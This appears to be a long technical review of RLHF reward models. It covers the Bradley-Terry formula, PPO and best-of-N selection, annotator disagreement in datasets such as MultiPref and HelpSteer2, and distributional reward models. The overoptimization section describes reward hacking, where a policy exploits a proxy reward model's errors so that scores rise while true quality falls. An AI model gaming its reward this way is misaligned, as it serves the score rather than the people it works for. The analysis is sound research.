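# Reward models that represent annotator disagreement, and their effect on PPO training and best-of-N selection

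## Reward models, PPO and best-of-N selection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or define a good answer in a formula, so developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to adjust the language model. A standard reward model outputs one number per response. However, people who compare the same two responses often choose differently, and a single number captures little of that disagreement.

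### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each task gave between 6 and 36. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Other projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer one of two responses, A or B. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five- and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Developers usually reduce the grade to "A" or "B" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

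The rule that connects comparisons to scores is older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

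The function σ is the logistic function, so a reward difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 to 0.73 and a difference of 3 to 0.95. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions, so the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry reward has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues did this by shifting the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

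To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs one number. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses.

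### Five annotators and one pair

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and three of them prefer A. A hard label records only the majority's choice, "A". A soft label records 0.6, the fraction of annotators who chose A. With a soft label c, and writing Δ for the reward margin r(A) − r(B), the loss becomes:

loss = −[c · log σ(Δ) + (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(Δ))]

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − c. For c = 0.6, it reaches zero at a margin of Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. For a 4–1 vote, where c = 0.8, the margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. With the hard label, c equals 1 and the slope is negative at every finite margin, so training keeps pushing A's score up relative to B's, as it would after a 5–0 vote. In practice, other comparisons and a short training run limit the margin.

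Training on the five votes as separate comparisons gives the same result as training on the soft label, because the average of three losses for A and two for B is the soft-label loss. Majority voting, not the Bradley-Terry formula, therefore discards the minority votes.

However, the formula can't distinguish near-indifference from strong disagreement. Perhaps A is slightly better than B, all five annotators are close to indifferent, and small accidents of attention decided the split. Or perhaps three annotators strongly want what A offers and two strongly object to it. Both cases give a soft label of 0.6 and a margin of 0.405. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize Bradley-Terry models for this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, arguing that soft labels preserve the disagreement but the model can express it only by shrinking the margin. Distributional reward models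 try to represent disagreement separately by outputting a spread as well as an average.

### PPO and the KL penalty

One use of a finished reward model is further training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, and in its vocabulary the language model is the policy, written π. The policy receives a prompt x and writes a complete response y. The reward model scores the response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, with a cap on how far each update can move them. The changed policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. PPO seeks the policy with the highest average value of

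r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Averaged over the responses that π writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. A response that the new policy writes e² (about 7.4) times as often as the reference model costs 2β in reward. With a large β the policy stays close to where it started, and with β at zero it can go wherever the reward leads. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty of this kind in 2026.

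*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the exact solution to the penalised objective. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. PPO only approximates this policy, but the formula shows that a low β can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity, even when the reward model reproduces the annotators' vote exactly. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and the reward model matches the 3–2 vote by scoring A 0.405 higher than B. At β = 1 the best policy favours A by e^0.405, or 1.5 to 1, which is the annotators' own 60–40 split. At β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so when the policy writes one of the two responses, it writes A 98% of the time.

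### Best-of-N

Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without changing the language model. The model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This requires computing N responses for every query. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

Best-of-N selects the response with the highest score, regardless of the margin. If A has the highest score, it is selected whether it leads B by 0.405 or by 4. The size of the margin does affect PPO, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty coefficient β. Replacing hard labels with soft ones can therefore change a PPO run substantially without changing any best-of-N choice, as long as the ranking of the responses stays the same. This means an improved reward model may not help PPO and best-of-N equally.

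PPO and best-of-N also differ in how far they depart from the original model. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only 10.0 for N = 60,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe best-of-N as searching near the initial policy, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. In their PPO runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

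Distance from the original model matters because a reward model learns from a limited set of responses, usually written by the original model or a close relative. A search for high scores finds good responses, but also ones that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training comparisons and still be badly wrong about the responses that optimization selects. Best-of-N can find overrated responses only among N ordinary samples, whereas PPO can make a rare kind of response common, build on it, and arrive at text unlike anything the annotators compared. PPO can therefore exploit the reward model's errors more than best-of-N can. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

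### Overoptimization

The resulting failure, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimization or reward hacking. Measuring it with people is expensive because they would have to judge new responses at every stage of optimization. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a design that many later experiments share. They replaced human judgment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

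The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method. a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b). They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

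Two of their findings complicate the view that PPO is the more dangerous method. First, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence, and PPO reached the higher peak in gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Second, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner along the same curve, although they warned that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, β can keep the policy from moving too far, but getting more quality at the same KL divergence takes a better reward model.

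Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and analysed how much a proxy trained on more comparisons can improve the policy. In their analysis, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain. Even when that is log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. Their measurements closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, both for best-of-N and for a calculated approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy. They did not run PPO, so the law is less certain there.

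Neither study includes disagreement between people. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the preferred response was always the one with the higher gold-model score. Aouad and colleagues also tried random labels, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences, and found much the same law with a slightly looser fit. But those reversals were noise around a single underlying score, which averages out, whereas annotators who want different things have no single underlying score.

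### Disagreement and estimation uncertainty

Suppose a restaurant owner asks five customers whether they prefer a hot curry or a mild one, and three choose hot. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all customers who prefer hot runs from about 15% to 95%. If 5,000 customers answer in the same proportion, the interval narrows to between 59% and 61%. The owner then knows the share quite precisely, but about two in five customers still prefer the mild curry.

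Estimation uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as more is collected, but no amount of data removes disagreement among annotators. A soft label of 0.6 from five annotators involves both, since it is a rough estimate of a split that may be real. Either can also occur without the other. A reward model may have ample evidence that people are divided over a blunt answer to a political question, and almost none about a strangely formatted answer that everybody would dislike.

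Estimation uncertainty and annotator disagreement also call for different responses. More comparisons, or caution about unfamiliar text, can reduce the damage from estimation uncertainty. The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured is largely a problem of this type, because their gold model's judgments were consistent. Better estimation cannot settle what the reward should represent when annotators disagree. Liu and colleagues list an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, a personal reward for each user and a robust aggregate as possible targets. The same arithmetic can penalize a response whose score is unreliable, which guards against error, or one that people disagree about, which amounts to a decision about how much a minority's objection should count.

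Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that more study was needed of how their models behave on inputs where people disagree. Their reward model gave PPO a single number per response, and would have given a best-of-N selector the same number. This section covers what changes in the trained policy, and in the response that best-of-N returns, when the reward represents the spread of annotators' opinions as well as their average.

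## How often annotators disagree, and why

How much a distributional reward model could help depends on how often annotators disagree, and on whether their splits reflect real differences of opinion. A first estimate comes from three early RLHF datasets, in which annotators agreed 63% to 73% of the time, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every pair of responses divided people in the same proportion, 63% agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25, and 73% agreement a split of about 84 to 16.

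An average like this could come from a little disagreement on every pair or a lot on a few. Finding out which requires several people's votes on each pair, but developers have usually published only one label per pair. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to release the individual votes.

### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

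MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses, and four people judged each pair. Two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are. Each annotator either declared a tie or marked one response as significantly or slightly better.

The version of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset that Zhang and colleagues used has about 12,000 pairs of responses, with three to five annotators per pair. Each annotator scored the helpfulness of each response separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

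Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant rather than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples held out for testing, the share of such pairs is higher for MultiPref, at 15% (74 of 500), than for HelpSteer2, at 12% (69 of 576).

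The gap between 39% and 24% is hard to interpret because the two datasets differ in design. MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's preferences are differences between separate scores. The number of votes also varies, and a pair with more votes has more chances to show dissent. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) started with three annotators and added two more only when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 annotators.

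Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when annotators always match and 0 when they match no better than chance. The quadratic version weights each mismatch by its squared distance on the scale, so opposite ends of MultiPref's five-step scale count 16 times as much as neighbouring labels. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so weighted disagreement was 73% and 61% of the chance level, respectively.

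### Spread and polarisation

Wang, He and colleagues compared the separate helpfulness scores for each response in HelpSteer2. The scores were at least two points apart for 43.5% of responses. Some of these disagreements were mild, such as scores of 2, 3 and 4, but 24.3% of responses received both low and high scores. In MultiPref, 45.6% of pairs had votes on opposite sides. This is more than the 39% that Zhang and colleagues reported, probably because the higher figure includes pairs with only slight preferences. The polarised share of MultiPref was 11.4%, close to the 11% with significant preferences on both sides.

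Disagreement also depended on which quality annotators were judging. MultiPref's annotators judged harmlessness separately and were unanimous on 87.1% of items. Wang, He and colleagues conclude that annotators are more polarised on subjective qualities. However, many prompts may raise no safety issue, which would leave annotators little to disagree about.

HelpSteer2's correctness scores are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Correctness should be less a matter of taste than helpfulness, yet 42.0% of responses had correctness scores at least two points apart and 24.2% had both low and high ones, almost the same percentages as for helpfulness. Some annotators may have missed factual errors that others caught, or let their general impression of a response influence its correctness score. Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness scores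 in the released data, which fits either explanation.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
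| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including hallucinations | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discussed factors such as style in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Both answers are reasonable, and an annotator's choice depends mostly on how much detail they want.

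One underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself in prose as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed the database's command prompt and waited for input. The annotators had to guess which kind of response the user wanted, and either guess is reasonable.

Refusals account for far more of the disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to test harmlessness. Even when both responses refuse, annotators can disagree about which is better, for example when one lectures the user and the other simply declines. How common each cause of disagreement is therefore depends partly on which prompts the developers collected.

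### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by annotators. They attribute more than 75% of it at least partly to factors such as complexity, verbosity and the interpretation of vague prompts. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) give some independent support in *Beyond the Binary*. They drew 150 pairs from six other datasets, and for 106 of the prompts, at least two of their three annotators judged that more than one answer could be correct. This shows that people could often disagree legitimately, but not how much of the actual disagreement is legitimate. They also found 26 pairs in which the two responses were close paraphrases, so people may disagree about these pairs without strongly preferring either response.

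The evidence for the taxonomy is limited. To test it, three authors independently coded 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The coders agreed moderately well but often differed over why annotators had disagreed about a pair.

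Nearly all the frequencies in the table are multiples of 2%, which suggests they came from these 50 pairs. If so, the 24% for errors in HelpSteer2 is 12 pairs (95% confidence interval about 13% to 38%), and the 14% in MultiPref is seven pairs (about 6% to 27%). Each column adds up to about 160% because the causes overlap, so a pair listed under verbosity may also contain a factual error.

Errors in a response can also cause disagreements that look like differences of taste. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, but both are methods for other problems. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics can compare the responses only on style. MultiPref used both experts and crowdworkers, which could have the same effect if the experts notice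 mistakes that the crowdworkers miss.

The frequency of diverging pairs doesn't rule out carelessness either. If all annotators preferred the same response in every pair but each picked the wrong one 10% of the time, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs, not far below the 39% in MultiPref. Significant preferences on both sides are harder to explain as mistakes, but they occur in only about one pair in eight. A better test would be to have the same people judge the same pairs again some weeks later, since they should repeat their real preferences but usually not their mistakes. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair but were not designed to compare repeated judgments by the same person.

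It is unreasonable, given the evidence, to treat all disagreement between annotators as noise. Style and interpretation are probably the most common causes, but we can't say precisely how much disagreement comes from taste. In HelpSteer2, errors may account for a substantial minority of disagreements.

### What three to five votes can show

A few votes on a pair are weak evidence of how a larger population would divide, even if every vote is sincere. If 70% of people prefer A, four annotators will still be unanimous 25% of the time, and three will be unanimous 37% of the time. Votes on thousands of pairs can still show that long answers tend to divide people, and a reward model can learn that pattern, but the votes can't reliably show which individual pairs are contested.

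The votes also come from particular groups. MultiPref's annotators were fluent English speakers recruited through the website Prolific, and HelpSteer2's were about 1,000 people based in the United States. People elsewhere may disagree with each other about topics on which these annotators agree.

### HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM

Researchers who train distributional reward models also use two newer datasets. One, HelpSteer3's preference data (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*), contains 40,476 pairs of responses, each with three to five initial annotators. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The prompts include general requests, science, programming and 13 natural languages other than English. Annotators chose among six grades, ranging from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie.

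The strength of annotators' preferences varied with the company that managed them. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, with ratings peaking near "better" on each side. Translated's annotators, who judged the multilingual prompts, gave ratings clustered around the middle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training is the reason, some of the apparent strong disagreement comes from the instructions rather than the annotators' own opinions.

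The PersonalLLM dataset has about eight responses to each prompt, written by strong language models, and scores for each response from ten open reward models. It contains no human votes. *PersonalLLM* (2024) describes how to simulate a user by giving each reward model a weight and adding up the weighted scores. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, builds on this method with 100 simulated users, each with a randomly drawn set of weights.

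Fang and colleagues use the data more directly, treating each of the ten reward models as a voter for whichever response it scores higher. Eight responses give 28 pairs per prompt, and each pair gets ten votes. A 6–4 result means that six reward models ranked the pair one way and four the other. The models may differ because of their training data, their underlying language models or error, so their splits may reflect estimation uncertainty more than disagreement among people. Results on PersonalLLM can show whether a method handles conflicting scores, but they are weak evidence about human disagreement.

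### What preprocessing removes

Developers often filter out the disagreement that a distributional model needs before training begins. Nvidia's teams did this in all three of their datasets. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues kept only the three most similar annotations for each sample and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, this filtering removed about half of all annotations. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preferences as well as misunderstandings.

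*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the dataset with direct comparisons, scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It keeps the three most similar votes, then averages and rounds them. This can make a contested pair look unanimous. If five annotators vote −2, −2, 2, 2 and 2, the rule keeps the three 2s and records a clear preference for the second response, discarding the two votes for the first.

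They also excluded the 10% of tasks whose three remaining votes were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. Wang, Zeng and colleagues applied similar rules to HelpSteer3, excluding widely spread votes partly because they suggested an "overly subjective" task, and report a kappa of 0.890. These high values cover only the votes that survived the filters, so they are not evidence that people agreed in the first place. A soft label computed from those votes would understate the original disagreement.

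Fang and colleagues, who aim to model disagreement, keep more of it but still remove the most evenly split pairs. They count a tie as half a vote for each side, compute each response's share of the votes, and discard any pair at exactly 0.5. Slight and clear preferences count the same, so they discard a 2–2 vote in MultiPref even if all four annotators had clear preferences. The closest remaining vote is two to one with one tie, which gives a soft label of 0.625.

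Discarding pairs that split annotators evenly makes sense for hard labels, because there is no majority to record, but a soft label can be 0.5. Without these pairs, a reward model's supposedly contested training data lacks the cases that divided annotators most evenly.

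## How reward models represent disagreement

A Bradley-Terry model already allows for some disagreement. Fang and colleagues write a response's value to a given person as its score plus random noise, which follows the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) for every response. The difference between two such values follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the score varies between responses, so the model treats opinions about a recipe and a refusal as equally spread out. Distributional reward models let the spread, and sometimes the shape, depend on the response.

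Suppose ten people rate a response from 0 to 4. Eight give it a 4 and two give it a 0. A scalar model that minimises squared error on these ratings outputs their mean, 3.2. It would also output 3.2 if eight people had given a 3 and two had given a 4, even though nobody would then have rated the response below 3. How much more information a distributional model retains depends on which distribution shapes it can output and on whether its training labels record the raters' differences.

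### Gaussian models trained on votes

A Gaussian reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, built one from the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Its final layer has two outputs instead of the usual one. The first is μ. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), converts the second, z, into σ and ensures that σ is positive.

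The training data are ordinary pairwise votes. The model assumes that an annotator's value for A comes from A's bell curve, that the value for B comes independently from B's, and that the annotator picks the higher one. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is called a probit formula, and the loss is −log of the probability it gives to the observed vote. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 92% of people will prefer A. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 68%.

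Annotators don't label the spread, σ, directly. Training raises σ for a kind of response when its wins and losses are less predictable than the means imply. The votes on a single pair determine only the ratio in the formula, so Fang and colleagues add anchor labels to fix the scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend σ to measure hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They state that σ does not represent estimation uncertainty. However, their definition of hidden context also covers annotators' irrational or noisy decisions, so a large σ can reflect mistakes as well as differences of opinion.

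They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some votes concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models could at first infer the criterion from the prompt, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, they used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. Differences between responses then accounted for 0.53 of the reward variance, with the rest coming from σ, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for models trained on a single criterion. The learned spread therefore responds to conflicting standards, at least when the conflict is this large and the input doesn't reveal which standard applies.

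*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), or PURM, also gives each response a Gaussian distribution over rewards but models votes differently. The rewards r_A and r_B are drawn from their Gaussians, and A then wins with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. The loss uses the average of this probability over all possible pairs of rewards. When both standard deviations are zero, PURM is exactly a Bradley-Terry model, and a gap of 2 between the means gives A 88% of the votes, whereas the probit formula would give A every vote. When both standard deviations are 1, the same gap gives A about 82% of the votes under PURM.

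PURM's spread would persist with unlimited data if annotators kept disagreeing, so in principle it measures disagreement. But nothing in its loss separates disagreement among annotators from poor prediction of their votes, and the two look the same when each pair has only one vote.

### Ties and strengths of preference

The probit loss uses only which response won. Zhang and colleagues designed a Gaussian model, Mean-Var (KL), that also uses ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. They divide the reward gap r_A − r_B into five ranges:

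- above 1.5, a significant preference for A
- from 0.5 to 1.5, a slight preference for A
- between −0.5 and 0.5, a tie
- from −1.5 to −0.5, a slight preference for B
- below −1.5, a significant preference for B

The area under the gap's bell curve within each label's range is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label. Training minimises the KL divergence between these predictions and the labels annotators actually chose.

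Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators slightly prefer A, 12% significantly prefer it and 12% call it a tie. If both are 2, it predicts that 43% significantly prefer A and 19% significantly prefer B. Although a bell curve has only one peak, a wide one puts most of its area in the two outer ranges, so this model can represent polarised votes. It can also distinguish a 3–2 split between people with strong views from a 3–2 split between people who barely care, whereas a soft label would be 0.6 for both.

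Mean-Var (KL) also drops the assumption that an annotator's two judgments are independent. Two long answers may each divide people, yet nobody who compares them has much reason to prefer either. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a correlation ρ equal to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant η between 0 and 1. The variance of the gap becomes

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If both responses have equal standard deviations and ρ = 0.5, the correlation halves the variance of the gap between their rewards. A pair with many ties can therefore have a narrow range of gaps even if the model treats both responses as controversial. The correlation applies only during training, because new responses have no votes.

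Zhang and colleagues found training more stable with the logistic function in place of Φ, and used it in all their experiments. A standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81, not 1, so the spread fitted by the loss is about 1.8 times the σ that the model outputs. The model's σ is therefore not literally the standard deviation of annotators' rewards, though this doesn't affect its use for ranking responses by how divisive they are.

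Mean-Var (KL) learns from several people's labels on the same pair, so its training data directly include annotators' disagreements, along with any mistakes they made.

### Gaussian models trained on ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) fits Gaussians to ratings instead of votes. The model, URM, learns from HelpSteer2's scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each attribute, it outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. It combines the attributes into one reward using a weighted sum, with weights either fixed in advance or produced by a small additional network.

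They tried two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the rating R, which apart from a constant is

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

A larger s reduces the penalty for ratings far from μ but increases the first term. Minimizing this loss on the ten ratings in the example gives μ = 3.2 and s = 1.6. The value of s shows that raters differed, but the bell curve describes their ratings badly. When its values are rounded to the nearest rating, the curve puts 43% of raters at 4, only 5% at 0, and more than half at 1, 2 or 3, which nobody gave.

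In this case, a reader who knows that the scale runs from 0 to 4 could still recover the split, because no other set of ratings has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. This is possible because every rating is at one end of the scale or the other, but it is not possible in general. For example, five ratings of 1 and five of 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but so does a set with one 0, one 1, six 2s, one 3 and one 4. Annotators are evenly divided in the first set and mostly agree in the second, yet a Gaussian model gives the same output for both.

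The second loss draws a random reward from the predicted bell curve and takes its squared distance from R. Averaged over the draws, this equals (μ − R)² + s², so the loss pushes the spread s towards zero however much the raters differ. Lou and colleagues found that this version ranked responses better but that the likelihood version quantified uncertainty better, and they used the likelihood version wherever uncertainty mattered.

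URM's variance is meant to represent the randomness of human preferences, but the loss uses one score per attribute for each response, not separate scores from several raters. The model can therefore learn a spread only when responses that it represents similarly have different scores. Those scores may differ because raters have different tastes, or because the raters noticed a difference between the responses that the model's representation doesn't capture.

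URM's variance mixes annotator disagreement with estimation uncertainty. Lou and colleagues tested URM on numerical calculations, chosen as unfamiliar material, and its variance was much larger than on familiar text. Differences in taste do not explain the increase, because a calculation has one correct answer. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources of variance are usually hard to distinguish. URM also adds up the attributes' variances without weighting them, so disagreement about verbosity raises its total uncertainty as much as equal disagreement about correctness.

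### Categories and ordered ratings

A classifier can avoid assuming a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with five outputs, one for each possible helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2. Softmax converts the outputs into probabilities, and the loss is the KL divergence from the raters' actual distribution. For the ten raters, the best possible output is 20% at the lowest rating and 80% at the highest, which preserves everything except who gave which rating.

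This design needs several separate ratings of each response, so Zhang and colleagues could not train it on MultiPref, whose annotators compared responses directly. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings on the scale. The product is 0.16 in the example and can be at most 0.25. An even split between the second and fourth ratings on the scale would score zero, although the classifier's full output would still show the split.

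KL divergence also ignores the order of the categories. If a rater gave a 4, probability placed on 3 costs as much as the same probability placed on 0. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, address this with a loss based on optimal transport, the least costly way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between categories. Their model, DPRM, has six categories with fixed rewards:

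| Category | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The loss for moving probability from one category to another is the amount moved times the difference between their rewards. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. A model that wrongly puts the 10% on "not helpful, harmless" has a loss of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts them on "not helpful, harmful", the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy would be the same for both errors, and so would KL divergence, which differs from it only by a constant for a given target.

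However, "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" have the same reward, so moving probability between them does not change the loss. Training with this loss therefore cannot make the model distinguish a useless answer from a useful but dangerous one, even though these are very different opinions. For PPO, Li and colleagues multiply each category's probability by its reward and add the results, so the policy receives a single number with no separate measure of spread.

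DPRM also uses a simulated crowd, because Li and colleagues had no suitable data from real crowds. They asked a commercial language model to estimate how a broad population would judge each of 24,000 responses. They then asked it to play individual characters, such as a 50-year-old chief executive, and added each character's judgment to the distribution as one more vote. DPRM therefore predicts a language model's estimate of how people would disagree.

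A reward model can learn probabilities over categories from pairwise votes, without ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this in a second version of their model, which uses ten evenly spaced reward levels from 0 to 1. The predicted probability that response A beats response B is the total probability of every combination in which A's level is higher, plus half the probability that the levels are equal. This version can output a distribution with two peaks. To stabilise training, they added a small bonus for spreading probability across levels, so some of the spread comes from the training method rather than the annotators.

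*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise treats quality as a random variable and the qualities of two competing responses as independent. Its model learns a probability for each of several ordered ratings. It also uses coarse quality labels, such as good, normal or bad. A method called region flooding divides the ratings into regions and concentrates a response's probability in the region that matches its label. This ties the ratings to an absolute standard, but it could also erase a minority's opinion. If the example response were labeled only "good", region flooding would move the 20% of probability at 0 to the top of the scale.

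### Quantiles

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes a distribution of ratings by its quantiles. The 20% quantile, for example, is the value that 20% of ratings fall below. The paper's model, QRM, predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, for each of 19 attributes. Each of these 361 predictions comes from a separate linear regression on features from a frozen language model.

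The regression learns the quantile at level τ with an asymmetric loss. A rating above the prediction adds τ to the loss per unit of distance, and a rating below it adds 1 − τ. At τ = 0.05, overshooting a rating adds 19 times as much loss as undershooting it by the same distance, so the best prediction is near the bottom of the ratings. For the ten raters, the quantiles at 5%, 10% and 15% are all 0 and those from 25% to 95% are all 4, which shows that opinion is split. At exactly 20%, any value between 0 and 4 has the same loss.

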